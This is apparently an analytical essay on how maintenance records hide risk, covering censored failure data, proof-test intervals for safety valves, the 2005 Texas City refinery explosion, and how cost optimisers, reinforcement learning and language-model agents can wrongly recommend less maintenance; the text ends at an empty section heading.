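The model predicts four failures per million running hours whatever the replacement interval, but extending the interval from 2,000 to 6,000 hours would raise the number of failures more than eightfold. Anyone relying on the model would conclude that replacing working parts prevents no failures and that the cheapest policy is to stop replacing them.

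A careful analyst could notice from the records that the risk of failure rises with age. Of 1,000 parts, about eight fail before 2,000 hours, and about seven of those fail in the second thousand. With a constant failure rate, the split would be about four and four. But eight failures are too few to estimate precisely how fast the risk is rising. Suppose the analyst assumes a Weibull formula and correctly estimates the exponent at 3. The 95% confidence interval still runs from about 1.3 to 5.4, which puts the chance of failure by 6,000 hours anywhere between about 3% and 95%. More records from the same schedule would narrow the range, but the narrower range would be reliable only if the formula still holds after 2,000 hours, and those records could not reveal, for example, a seal that turns brittle at 3,000 hours.

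Long replacement intervals are more informative than short ones, which reveal nothing about longer intervals. Ganesaraman and Kulkarni (2026), in *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling*, study plants that replace each machine when it fails and all machines together at regular intervals. They prove that a run with a long interval also reveals what every shorter interval would have cost, because the operator sees the failures in order.

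Sensors help because they can show wear in a part that hasn't failed, but they help less if observation always stops early. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) gives a formula in which readings late in a part's life count for much more than early ones in predicting when it will fail. By this formula, if damage builds up evenly and the sensor noise is constant, watching the first half of a part's life provides half the available information about its present condition but only an eighth of the information about when it will fail.

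### What to do with parts that never failed

Leaving out censored parts, the easiest way to handle them, skews the sample towards short lives because, as Ganesaraman and Kulkarni point out, long-lived machines are the most likely to be censored. The operator then replaces machines too often. In the Weibull example, the eight failed parts lasted about 1,500 hours on average, whereas parts of this kind would last about 8,900 if left alone. Counting each replacement as a failure also understates part life, because every part then appears to have failed by 2,000 hours.

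The standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. At each age when a part fails, it divides the number of failures by the number of parts still in service just before. One minus that fraction is the share that survived, and multiplying these shares together gives the chance of surviving to any age:

S(t) = product of (1 − failures / parts still in service), over all failure ages up to t

Suppose a plant starts with ten bearings. One fails at 1,000 hours. At 1,500 hours the plant closes a production line and removes its four working bearings. One of the remaining five fails at 1,800 hours. The estimated chance of surviving past 1,800 hours is 9/10 × 4/5, or 72%, so the estimated chance of failing by then is 28%. Leaving out the four removed bearings would give 33%, and assuming that they would all have survived would give 20%.

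Tichy (2025), in *The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units*, rewrites the formula as a sum of contributions from each part. A failed bearing counts as one failure. A removed bearing counts as a fraction of a failure, estimated from the bearings that stayed in service, which here is one-fifth. The total is 2.8 failures among ten bearings, which again gives 28%. This form makes it easy to see the estimator's assumption that the removed bearings would have fared like the ones that stayed. The assumption is reasonable if the four bearings were removed because a line closed, but not if a technician removed them because they were grinding.

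Medical researchers can often rely on this assumption. *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?* (2017) explains that patients usually join a study at random times and that the study ends on a fixed date, which has nothing to do with anyone's health. <br>

Kaplan-Meier suits a plant that replaces every part at 2,000 hours, because a fixed replacement age works much like the fixed end date described in *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?*, though the estimate stops at 2,000 hours. It does not suit a plant whose crew replaces parts when they look worn. Bedford (2004), in *Assessing the impact of preventive maintenance based on censored data*, calls it "most unlikely" that the assumption of independent censoring holds when preventive maintenance does the censoring. Bunea (2003) explains in *Mathematical Models for Reliability Data* that a good crew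 tries to prevent failures without wasting useful life, so ideally it replaces a part shortly before the part would have failed. The assumption therefore fits worse as the crew gets better at timing replacements.

Suppose a second plant uses the same part, with the same Weibull distribution of lifetimes, but doesn't replace it at fixed intervals. Its crew replaces nine in ten parts just before they would fail, whatever their age, and the rest fail in service. The table compares the results of three ways of treating the replaced parts in the analysis for each plant.

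| Treatment of replaced parts | Fixed replacement at 2,000 hours: estimated chance of failure by 2,000 hours | Replacement just before failure: estimated chance of failure by 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 100% | 19.4% |
| Count them as failures | 100% | 19.4% |
| Kaplan-Meier | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| True value without replacement | 0.8% | 19.4% |

In the second plant, the two crude methods happen to work. The parts that the crew misses are a random sample of all parts, so their lifetimes are typical, and the parts that it catches were about to fail. Kaplan-Meier assumes that the caught parts were as healthy as the rest, so it understates the risk by a factor of nine. Its estimate of 2.1% is close to the risk under current practice, but an analyst would mistake it for the underlying risk.

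An analyst can't tell from the second plant's records which method is right. The records would look the same if half the parts could last more than 19,000 hours, instead of about 8,850, and the crew replaced them for reasons unrelated to wear. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2007) describes the general result. An analyst sees only whether failure or maintenance came first, and when, and many combinations of part life and crew behaviour fit those observations, no matter how many are collected.

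To get further, an analyst has to assume something about the crew. One possible assumption is *random signs censoring*, which means the chance that the crew replaces a part before it fails doesn't depend on when it would have failed, as in the second plant. Lindqvist notes that analysts can then always recover the distribution of part lives. The repair alert model, which Lindqvist developed with two colleagues, adds a function for how alert the crew is over time.

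Data can sometimes rule out random signs censoring but can't confirm it. Bunea discusses pressure relief valve records from a Swedish nuclear station. They contained four events that the staff would have tried to avoid and 248 others. The pattern of events was consistent with random signs, but Bunea cautions that this isn't evidence that the model fits.

With better records, an analyst can make a weaker assumption. *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) sets out methods for cases where censoring depends only on the treatment and on recorded characteristics. If a vibration reading prompted the replacement and the plant kept the reading, an analyst can compare the replaced part with parts that had the same reading and stayed in service. This also requires overlap, meaning that some parts with that reading must have stayed in service. If a crew replaces every part above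 a vibration limit, the analyst has no comparison parts for readings above that limit.

### Faulty labels in work orders

All of these methods require data on which events were failures, and maintenance records are often vague about that. Reliability databases distinguish critical failures from degraded ones, where a part is in poor condition, and incipient ones, where it is just starting to go wrong. Bunea associates the two milder kinds with preventive maintenance, while risk calculations mainly use critical failures. If a technician finds a cracked bearing during a scheduled visit and writes "bearing replaced", the near-failure is recorded as routine work. If the second plant's crew did this for every part it caught, an analyst would have no reason to doubt the 2.1%.

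Some developers use maintenance work as the label for failure. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (Miller and Dubrawski, 2019) reviews two such studies. One, of cash machines, counted a failure whenever a maintenance ticket appeared, and the other, of military diesel engines, used unscheduled maintenance. Such labels partly measure what the crew decided to do. If a budget cut leads the crew to open fewer tickets, the machines will seem more reliable.

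Miller and Dubrawski also describe work on a truck fleet whose maintenance records were incomplete and written as free text. In another study, researchers had 19 years of inspection data on valves and swivels from oil and gas equipment, but most of the components had never failed. The researchers could not calculate a remaining life for those, so they instead predicted whether a component would fail within the next year. Even good entries may be hard to use if nobody connects them. Sheth (2026) writes in a trade column, *Why Water Utilities Need Better Asset History, Not Just More Maintenance Data*, that water utilities often review inspections and repairs as individual records and not as the history of one asset.

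Servicing a machine partway through its life can make a remaining-life label misleading even when the failure date is correct. Suppose a gearbox starts to vibrate at 1,000 hours, is repaired at 1,500 and fails at 5,000. A developer who works backwards from the failure will label the vibration at 1,000 hours with 4,000 hours of remaining life. Without the repair, the gearbox might have lasted only 800 hours from that point. A model trained on many such histories will learn that this vibration is not urgent. Miller and Dubrawski describe the same problem with a diagram of three machines. One wears out and fails, so its label is sound. Another gets maintenance before it fails, which distorts its early labels. The last never fails, so simple methods can't use it.

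A service can also improve a reading without restoring the part. Fresh grease, for example, may quiet a worn bearing without repairing the wear. Lindqvist describes models that give a machine a *virtual age*, which a repair reduces by some fraction. Suppose a service at 4,000 hours reduces the Weibull part's virtual age by a quarter, to 3,000 hours. Its chance of failing in the next 2,000 hours is then 9.3%, but a model that treats the part as new would predict 0.8%. Virtual age is hard to use in practice because, as Lindqvist notes, it often can't be determined from real data.

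Sensor readings can also reflect the maintenance schedule. *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* (2026) gives time since last maintenance as an example of information about wear that may be hidden in sensor data. Such information can make a sensor-based model more accurate, but a model that relies on it may forecast poorly when the schedule changes.

### How often models account for maintenance

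Miller and Dubrawski found "little to no work" on how maintenance changes the hidden wear of complex machines. They name this as one of two main gaps in the research, along with how components affect each other. Studies that did include maintenance commonly assumed that it made a part as good as new, which can be fair for a replaced bearing but is less so for a repaired engine. The gap is mainly in predictive maintenance. Reliability statisticians had modeled imperfect repair well before Lindqvist reviewed their models in 2007.

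The review is seven years old. A few recent papers show that the same simplifications persist, though they can't show how common the gap still is. Koutas and Straub assume that every replacement makes the component as good as new, and they use data from components that ran to failure to tune some of the policies they compare. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) specifies the effect of an overhaul by hand because its engine benchmark contains no maintenance actions.

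Even methods designed for censored data may be tested only on random censoring, which is easier to handle. *RULSurv* (2024) predicts the remaining life of ball bearings from a dataset in which every bearing ran to failure. To imitate industrial records, it censors 25%, 50% or 75% of the bearings at random, although it acknowledges that real plants may retire bearings early to avoid failure. Good results under random censoring don't show that the method would work where a crew had already replaced the bearings that were about to fail.

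## Safety devices and safety rules with clean records

A failing bearing usually gets noisy or hot, and production stops when it seizes. A safety device can fail without any such sign. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, an interlock stops a machine when someone opens its gate, and an emergency stop cuts the power when someone hits the button. Any of these can be broken for months while the plant runs exactly as before. People find the fault only when they test the device or when it doesn't work in an emergency.

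Engineers call this a hidden failure. Reliabilityweb's *P-F Curve for Reliability*, which draws on maintenance reviews at more than 500 industrial sites, reports that hidden failures often make up as much as 40% of the ways a complex industrial system can fail. It also reports that most traditional maintenance programmes cover fewer than a third of a plant's protective devices. Staff know about another third but ignore them, and often nobody knows the rest exist. These are a practitioner's rough figures, but a learning system would have the same gap in its data, because a device nobody has listed can't appear there.

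Protective devices are the hardest case of masked risk because their failures are hidden. If a plant stops changing the seals on its slurry pumps, many pumps will break within months and the mistake will be obvious. A failed relief valve can go unnoticed when nobody tests it, so the failure log stays clean until the pressure rises and the valve doesn't open.

### What a longer test interval does

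A *proof test* is a periodic test that reveals whether a safety device would work in an emergency. Two international standards, IEC 61508 and its counterpart for the process industries, IEC 61511, rate safety systems that rarely have to act by their average probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that the system will be dead when something calls on it. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator, gives the usual approximation:

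average probability of failure on demand = dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval / 2

The rate covers only failures that stop the device from protecting anyone and stay hidden until the next test. The formula divides by two because a failure can happen at any point between tests, so a failed device is out of action for half the interval on average.

Suppose a plant has 40 shutdown valves, each with a dangerous undetected failure rate of 2 per million hours. Each valve is needed in a real emergency once every ten years on average, and an accident follows if the valve has failed by then. The table covers five years, or 200 device-years.

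| | Test every year | Test every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Valves that go dead | About 3.5 | About 3.5 |
| Average time dead before the test | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Average probability of failure on demand | 0.0088 | 0.044 |
| Emergencies | 20 | 20 |
| Expected accidents | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Chance of no accident at all | 84% | 42% |

The standards group these probabilities into safety integrity levels that are a factor of ten apart, as exida's *Back to Basics 16* explains. Level 2 runs from 0.001 to 0.01 and level 1 from 0.01 to 0.1. The longer interval therefore takes the valves from level 2 down to level 1, even though the hardware is unchanged.

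The approximation assumes a single device with a constant failure rate, a test that finds every fault, and a repair that is quick and complete. HSE limits it to small probabilities and to devices that face no more than one demand a year and no more than two per test interval. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than 1. Here the product is 0.1 with yearly tests but 0.5 with five-yearly tests, which is not much less than 1. At the longer interval, the formula overestimates accidents because an accident will sometimes expose a failed valve before the test does. Allowing for that lowers the expected accidents from 0.88 to about 0.7.

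Assuming a constant failure rate is more worrying. If a valve becomes more likely to stick the longer it stands still, 0.044 is too low, and yearly tests can't show by how much. The plant would be extrapolating beyond its records, like the plant that replaced every part at 2,000 hours.

IEC 61511 requires operators to set the test frequency by this kind of calculation, according to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, and the law may impose other duties. A system that proposed test intervals from a plant's accident history would rely on much weaker evidence.

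### What a clean accident record can show

In the valve example, the longer interval makes accidents five times as likely, yet a plant that adopts it still has a 42% chance of going five years without one. Suppose an outsider thinks a plant is equally likely to test its valves every year or every five years. If the outsider then learns that the plant has gone five years without an accident, the odds should shift only to about two to one in favour of yearly tests.

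A simple statistical rule shows how little a clean record proves. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, quotes the statistician Hanley's 1983 rule of three. If none of n patients has suffered a certain harm, we can be 95% confident that the chance of it is at most about 3/n. This limit is the value of p, the chance of harm per patient, at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. The chance of no harm in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when p is close to 3/n.

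The 40 valves face about 20 emergencies in five years. If all 20 pass without a failure, the upper bound on the probability of failure on demand is about 0.15, which is too high even for level 1. To bring the bound down to 0.01, the threshold for level 2, the plant would need 300 emergencies without a failure, which would take 75 years at this rate.

The rule of three gives an upper limit, and treating it as a best estimate causes trouble. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the overestimate compounds when an analyst combines several probabilities, and that comparisons between options can become incoherent. For instance, an analyst might use 3/n for a valve type with no failures in 20 demands and the plain frequency for a type with one failure in 20. The estimated failure probability would then be 0.15 for the type with no failures and 0.05 for the type that failed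 once.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend starting from what people already know and updating it with the clean record. They note that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting estimates. With no failures in 20 demands, treating every probability as equally likely at the start gives an estimated failure probability of 0.045, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.024. When a safety valve's accident record is this thin, the estimate has to depend mostly on prior knowledge from test results, failure rates for similar valves and the engineering of the valve itself.

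A clean record, however long, bounds the risk only under current practice. Even if valves tested every year worked in a thousand emergencies, we wouldn't know whether a valve would work after five years without a test.

### Resnikoff's argument

Maintenance theorists saw this problem long before anyone trained a model on maintenance records. In a 1978 report, which *P-F Curve for Reliability* quotes at length, Resnikoff argued that the people who design maintenance programmes can't have the data they most want, which are data on critical failures that can kill people. No organisation will accept repeated deaths in order to collect failure statistics, so the designer has to aim for fewer than one expected death over the planned life of the equipment. The programme must therefore be designed without data from the failures it is meant to prevent, and if such data do accumulate, the programme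 has failed.

Nowlan and Heap added a practical reason in the same year. Working out how the risk of a failure changes with age requires data from many failures, but the operator has to take preventive measures after the first serious one, which ends the data collection. In Reliabilityweb's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance and Enterprise Asset Management Systems (EAM)*, maintenance consultant Daryl Mather writes that operators often respond to a critical failure by changing the design or installing a different machine, so even the few records that exist may describe equipment that is no longer there.

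Operators let minor failures happen because they don't matter much, so the records are full of them. A model trained on these records will be most accurate on failures like blown lamps and leaking taps. Its overall test score may be very good, but it will hardly reflect how well the model predicts failures that could kill someone.

The argument is strongest for failures that are both deadly and rare. Operators still have a way to make decisions without full information. An American rail regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, has a default strategy of starting with conservative choices and revising them as evidence comes in. That leaves open what evidence could justify a revision if accidents can't.

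### Tests, inspections and near misses as substitutes

Mather answers that a good maintenance programme produces safer kinds of data. Proof tests show how often devices stop working, and inspections find early signs of failure. Engineers can examine parts removed in working order in a workshop to find out how much life they had left. Near misses, where something went wrong but nobody got hurt, also provide data.

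This is a good reply to Resnikoff where proof tests are possible. In the valve example, yearly tests would find about 3.5 dead valves in 200 device-years, about 20 times the 0.18 accidents expected. Clean tests are also stronger evidence than clean accident records. If all 200 tests found a working valve, the rule of three would put the chance of finding a dead one at no more than 0.015. The average chance of a valve being dead over the year would be at most half that, 0.0075, which is within level 2.

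Even so, the small numbers make the estimate imprecise. If the tests found three dead valves, the 95% confidence interval for the average probability of failure on demand would run from about 0.0015 to 0.022, which includes values well inside both levels. A plant with 40 valves will usually need to pool its results with those of other plants, whose valves may have easier or harsher duty.

A manager may also misread a test log as evidence that the tests are a waste of money. More than 98% of the yearly tests will find nothing wrong, and a model that forecasts test results will correctly predict a pass nearly every time. But the formula already takes this high pass rate into account, and the tests are done to find the few failures. Until a test finds a failed device, the plant has no protection at that point.

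Many tests check only part of a device. HSE gives an illustrative example of a valve that has to close in an emergency. It has a dangerous failure rate of 0.016 a year and gets a full test every four years, so its average probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Moving the valve partway every three months reveals some faults, such as sticking, and lowers the probability to 0.015. But the partial test can't show whether the valve closes fully, and even running it every hour wouldn't bring the probability below 0.014.

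Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021) extends the formula to tests that miss some faults, which then stay hidden for the life of the device. If the yearly test on the 40 valves caught 90% of dangerous faults and the valves stayed in service for 20 years, their average probability of failure on demand would be 0.025 instead of 0.0088. The valves would be at level 1 from the start, even though their test log looked fine.

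Some tests in the records never took place. Mather describes a British utility whose system regularly showed that crews had completed 100% of their scheduled maintenance, when the real figure was about 25%. The crews had skipped jobs they considered useless or harmful, and Mather thinks they were right to. But a model trained on those records would have attributed the machines' condition to work that nobody did, or found that the recorded tests, whether or not they took place, made no difference.

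Inspection has limits too. *P-F Curve for Reliability* estimates that monitoring a machine's condition is often technically feasible for no more than 20% of the ways it can fail, and worth the money for fewer than half of those. Sensors have improved since that estimate, but many electronic faults still give no warning.

### Rules that leave no event behind

Much of industrial safety consists of rules about how people work. Guarding keeps hands away from moving parts. Under *lockout*, a worker who is about to repair a machine disconnects it from its power supply and locks the switch so that nobody can start it by mistake. For a dangerous job, such as welding near fuel, a supervisor checks the precautions and then issues a written authorisation called a *permit to work*. Some robots have a control system that slows or stops the arm when a person comes within a set distance.

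When one of these rules prevents an injury, there is usually no record of it. If a locked switch stops someone from starting a machine while a colleague is working on it, the attempt is recorded only if that person reports it. A proof test of a safety device produces a result, but no routine test shows which of last year's lockouts prevented an injury.

Suppose a factory does 20,000 repairs a year under lockout, and locking and unlocking takes 15 minutes per repair. It also does 10,000 small jobs a year, such as cleaning and outside adjustments, that don't need lockout. One repair in 200,000 leads to a serious injury with lockout, compared with the one in 2,000 that would without it. Over five years, the repairs most likely cause no injuries, while the small jobs cause 25 cuts and bruises.

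A model trained on the injury records would predict that jobs under lockout are the safest in the factory. If someone used it to find where to save time, the 5,000 hours a year spent on lockout would look like the obvious thing to cut. Dropping the rule would cause about ten serious injuries a year.

A model can make the opposite mistake with permits to work. Supervisors require them for the most dangerous jobs, so confounding by indication can make permits look useless or even harmful.

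Rule-breaking creates some variation, but the resulting data are a poor basis for learning. A worker who reaches past a guard and isn't hurt usually won't write it down, whereas an injury will probably lead to a report that mentions the missing guard. These records therefore exaggerate the danger of working without the guard. If a camera recorded every breach, the data might instead understate the danger, because experienced workers may break the rule only when they judge it safe.

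A robot's control system can log every slowdown. After a year, the log might show thousands of them, each with a few seconds of lost production, and no collisions. In a model optimised for output, a shorter distance or a higher speed limit would appear to save time without causing harm. Engineers can identify the mistake without waiting for a collision. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in the half-second that a robot might take to stop, so a limit of 0.5 metres is too short. The need for lockout is also clear without accident records, because anyone can see that a press would crush a person inside it.

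### Low injury rates before the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes several hidden failures. While restarting a unit after maintenance, operators pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without letting any out. An instrument showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound because worn parts had jammed it. The liquid overflowed and escaped through an old vent stack, and the vapour caught fire.

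The alarm on the drum below the stack also didn't work, because its float was damaged. Technicians often tested alarms of this type by pushing the float with a rod, which hid the defect. The Board doesn't think a working alarm would have prevented the release, but it might have given some people time to get away.

In July 2004, BP's Texas City refinery reported its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries, the measure BP's managers watched most closely. BP executives considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved. Three workers had died there in 2004, but BP's injury rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury.

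But other records showed that the number of incidents in which substances escaped from pipes and vessels rose from 399 to 607 a year between 2002 and 2004. If the incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rise is roughly 34% to 73%, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Counts of small releases can show a trend years before counts of explosions could.

Near misses work as warnings only if people report and investigate them. Eight serious releases of flammable material had come from the same stack in earlier years, and most start-ups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower, but neither BP nor the previous owner investigated. The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed as a risk that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. If that fear grows, staff report fewer near misses, and a model would treat the drop as an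 improvement.

The Board concludes that the low injury rate was a misleading guide to the risk of a major accident. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, and preventing falls doesn't keep a level alarm working. A model trained to predict injuries would have missed the same risk. One disaster can't show how weak the link between injury rates and major accidents is in general, because nobody investigates refineries with low injury rates where nothing blew up. But EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored* reports that the Board found a similar focus on injury rates before the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon offshore drilling rig.

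People at Texas City made a mistake very close to masked risk, though nothing in the Board's account involves a learned system. Safety reviewers decided that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario, partly because the tower had a level instrument and an alarm. The refinery then left both off its list of safety-critical equipment and maintained them poorly for years.

An industry comparison also showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity, and in 2004 managers set a goal of closing the 25% gap. But much of the recent increase in spending had come from breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, and the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the country for the share of time its equipment was available. A comparison by size and complexity doesn't account for the condition of the equipment, so a plant in bad repair can look like one that spends too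 much on maintenance.

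## From a risk score to a reduced schedule, and what follows

A misleading risk estimate does damage only when it leads to a change in the maintenance schedule. At Texas City, people made that change themselves. A learned system can make part of the change for them, and the damage then depends on the rule for setting maintenance work from risk estimates.

### Threshold rules

The simplest policy gives intensive care only to machines with a predicted risk above a cut-off. In the pump plant, the model predicts a risk of 4% for the corrosive-duty pumps and 8% for the clean ones. A cut-off of 10% puts every pump on standard care, and failures double from 72 to 144 a year. A cut-off of 5% moves intensive care from the 200 corrosive pumps to the 800 clean ones. Even if that care prevented 90% of the clean pumps' failures, total failures would rise to about 86 a year, and the plant would be paying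 for intensive care on four times as many pumps. No cut-off gives intensive care to the corrosive pumps alone, because the model ranks them as lower risk than the clean ones.

Threshold rules also assume that the machines most likely to fail benefit most from service. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) criticises hospital models that ignore treatment for making the same assumption. Greasing may not stop a pump with a cracked casing from failing, but it may be the only reason a pump with a 4% risk has a good record.

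Confounding by indication does less harm here. In the factory with rough machines, a model without maintenance as an input gives every machine the same risk, so a cut-off can't separate them. This bias matters more in systems that predict failures at several levels of service and choose the cheapest level.

### Cost optimisers

Such a system looks for the service frequency f with the lowest predicted cost:

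predicted cost = cost of a service visit × f + cost of a failure × predicted failures at f

Each extra visit adds its cost to the total, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the predicted failures enough to offset that cost. If the predicted failures stay flat or rise as f increases, every extra visit raises the total, and the optimiser will recommend the lowest frequency its settings allow.

Suppose a visit costs $500, a failure costs $20,000, and a machine with f visits a year really fails 0.6/f times a year. The plant now makes four visits a year. Its crew visits the worst machines most often, which happens to hide the benefit of the visits completely in the records. The model therefore predicts 0.15 failures a year at any visit frequency.

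| Visits a year | Actual failures a year | Actual yearly cost | Predicted yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | $12,500 | $3,500 |
| 2 | 0.30 | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| 4 (present) | 0.15 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 5 | 0.12 | $4,900 | $5,500 |
| 12 | 0.05 | $7,000 | $9,000 |

The optimiser recommends one visit a year, the minimum its settings allow, and predicts a saving of 30%, but the actual cost goes up two and a half times. It would recommend a visit every two years if the settings allowed it, so whoever set the minimum effectively chose the schedule.

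Entering a higher cost for failures won't make the system more cautious if the model predicts the same failure risk at every service frequency, because the expected cost of failures is then the same for every schedule. Even at $2 million per failure, the lowest-cost schedule would still be one visit a year. If the model predicts more failures with more service, a higher failure cost makes less frequent service look even better.

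Milder bias is much less costly. If the model estimated the effect of the visits at half its true size, it would recommend about three and a half visits a year, and the actual cost would be only about 6% above the lowest possible. The cost curve is fairly flat near its lowest point, so the estimated effect of maintenance can be quite wrong and the schedule still decent. The losses are large when the estimated effect almost vanishes or changes sign.

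### The winner's curse

When a manager compares many schedules, the one with the lowest estimated failures tends to look better than it is, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose 20 schedules would each lead to 100 failures a year, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 81 on average. A manager who picks that schedule will expect to prevent 19 failures a year but will prevent none. With 100 schedules to choose from, the lowest estimate will be about 75. The option that looks best probably has an error in its favour, an effect called the *winner's curse*.

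In maintenance, the curse probably biases the choice towards cutting maintenance. Plants have the least data on schedules with little maintenance, so the failure estimates for those schedules have the largest errors, and the optimiser picks the schedules whose estimates understate failures most.

Collecting more data of the usual kind may not fix this. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that reported gains from a data-driven policy. All but two used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new policy. Where papers defended this method, the usual grounds were that the model was accurate, that past decisions had been random, that the model was flexible enough to match reality, or that separate data had been used to choose the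 policy and to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues prove that large false gains can appear even when all four are true.

One reason is that developers restrain flexible models to keep them from fitting noise. Where there is little data, this restraint pulls estimates towards zero. The bias is hard to see in past data but can become large once a new policy moves decisions into regions where data are thin. This suggests that a maintenance model will tend to predict little effect from schedules a plant has rarely tried, which is close to the flat estimate in the table.

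To see how large the false gains could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in cities. They built the simulation so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. The usual method still estimated employment gains of about 60%, within the 22% to 75% range in published studies of real refugees. This shows that the method can predict large gains when there are none, but not that the published gains were false. One of the teams has since estimated its gains without relying on such a model.

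### Reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns a policy from rewards, either by trial and error or from logs of past decisions. It can plan over months, which suits maintenance because skipping a service saves money today but may cause a failure much later.

Researchers often train these systems towards goals that favour less maintenance work. In *Sequential Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Predictive Maintenance*, Chen and Liu (2025) trained two cooperating programs on jet-engine data. One decides whether to replace the engine now and is trained to leave as little unused life in it as possible. The other schedules the next inspection and is trained to make the interval as long as is safe. Chen and Liu report at least 15% less unused life at replacement, without unscheduled replacements, and inspection intervals nearly 10% longer.

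Chen and Liu used simulated engines that ran until they failed. So, unlike someone working from an airline's own logs, they knew how much life each engine had left and didn't have to account for past maintenance that hid danger.

A system trained on the logs of the factory with rough machines would associate extra service with added cost and more frequent failures. It would learn to skip the service for the same reason the cost optimiser does.

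Logs can also mislead because past crews made up for the maintenance they skipped. Suppose a busy crew sometimes postpones a monthly oil change but always catches up the month after. The log contains hundreds of postponements and hardly any failures. A system that scores each postponement by what happened next will count it as a saving, although the catch-up visit kept the machine running. If the new policy postpones the oil change every month, machines will soon be running on six-month-old oil, and the log has no examples of that. Better methods value a postponement by what would follow under the new policy, but they still have to extrapolate beyond the log, and those extrapolations are also subject to the winner's curse.

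Learning by trial and error on real machines would avoid that problem, at the price of real breakdowns.

### Language-model agents

An agent of this kind is a program in which a large language model calls other software to carry out a task. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes one that analyses work orders by writing and running code.

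Not every automated planner decides how much maintenance to do. Aer Lingus is rolling out one that builds maintenance plans from flight schedules, aircraft availability and staffing, according to Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning*. Those inputs help determine when the work can be done. A planner limited to them would pass on the error only if a person or another system had already removed necessary jobs from the list.

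An agent that copies past practice may protect a plant from masked risk. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes agents that recommend maintenance by looking up what people did in similar cases. If crews have always changed the seals on slurry pumps early, such an agent will probably recommend changing them early again. The danger arises when a manager asks an agent to find savings in the same records.

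Several recent benchmarks test agents on industrial maintenance. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has 141 tasks about cooling equipment in a data centre, with 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. The best of seven models, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks. Another language model graded the answers on whether the agent finished the task, retrieved the right data and verified its result. These criteria don't measure whether following the agent's advice would make machines fail more often.

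In one fairly similar task, the agent has to forecast a chiller's energy use, but the chiller was switched off during the period in the data, so the right answer is that the data are insufficient. A maintenance version could have the agent predict what would happen if a chiller got half its usual servicing, when it never has, and give full marks for answering that the records aren't enough to tell.

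Better access to data raises scores. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, reorganised the same records into a network of machines, sensors and events, and had GPT-4 write database queries instead of reading raw files. GPT-4's score rose from 65% to 82–83%. But accurate counting does not prevent confounding. In the factory with rough machines, an agent that counts perfectly will still report that the serviced machines fail more often.

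*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 39 tools and 99 tasks, seven of them about costs and benefits. The best agent tested, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, solved 80.8% of the tasks. One tool calculates the cost of maintenance from the number of visits a year. Another calculates the cost of failures from a failure probability, which the agent enters separately. If the agent halves the visits and leaves the probability unchanged, the calculated maintenance cost falls and the failure cost stays the same, as with the flat estimate. A careful agent could raise the probability, but neither tool estimates by how much.

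*IndustryAssetEQA* comes closest to testing the error, because 3,155 of its questions are about how the risk of failure would change under a different action or sensor reading. In one, a machine has gone 477 hours without maintenance on a component. According to the answer key, servicing that component just before the period in question would have reduced the risk from about 100% to about 0%.

The answer key comes from a statistical model that changes the maintenance entry and recalculates the risk. Its developers state that this method ignores hidden confounders. Experts reviewed the model, which may catch absurd answers, and in the example the model's estimate of the benefit of service is, if anything, too large. But for the factory with rough machines, the key would mark "skipping service lowers the risk" as correct, and an agent that noticed the confounding would be marked wrong. The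 full system agreed with the key on the direction of change in about nine cases out of ten, compared with 45% for language models without access to the risk model. This measures agreement with the risk model, so it would not reveal an error that the system and the model share.

Newer language models would probably score higher on all of these tests. But a higher score would not show that a model avoids giving advice based on confounded records, because none of the scoring methods described here penalises such advice.

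### What the AUC shows after deployment

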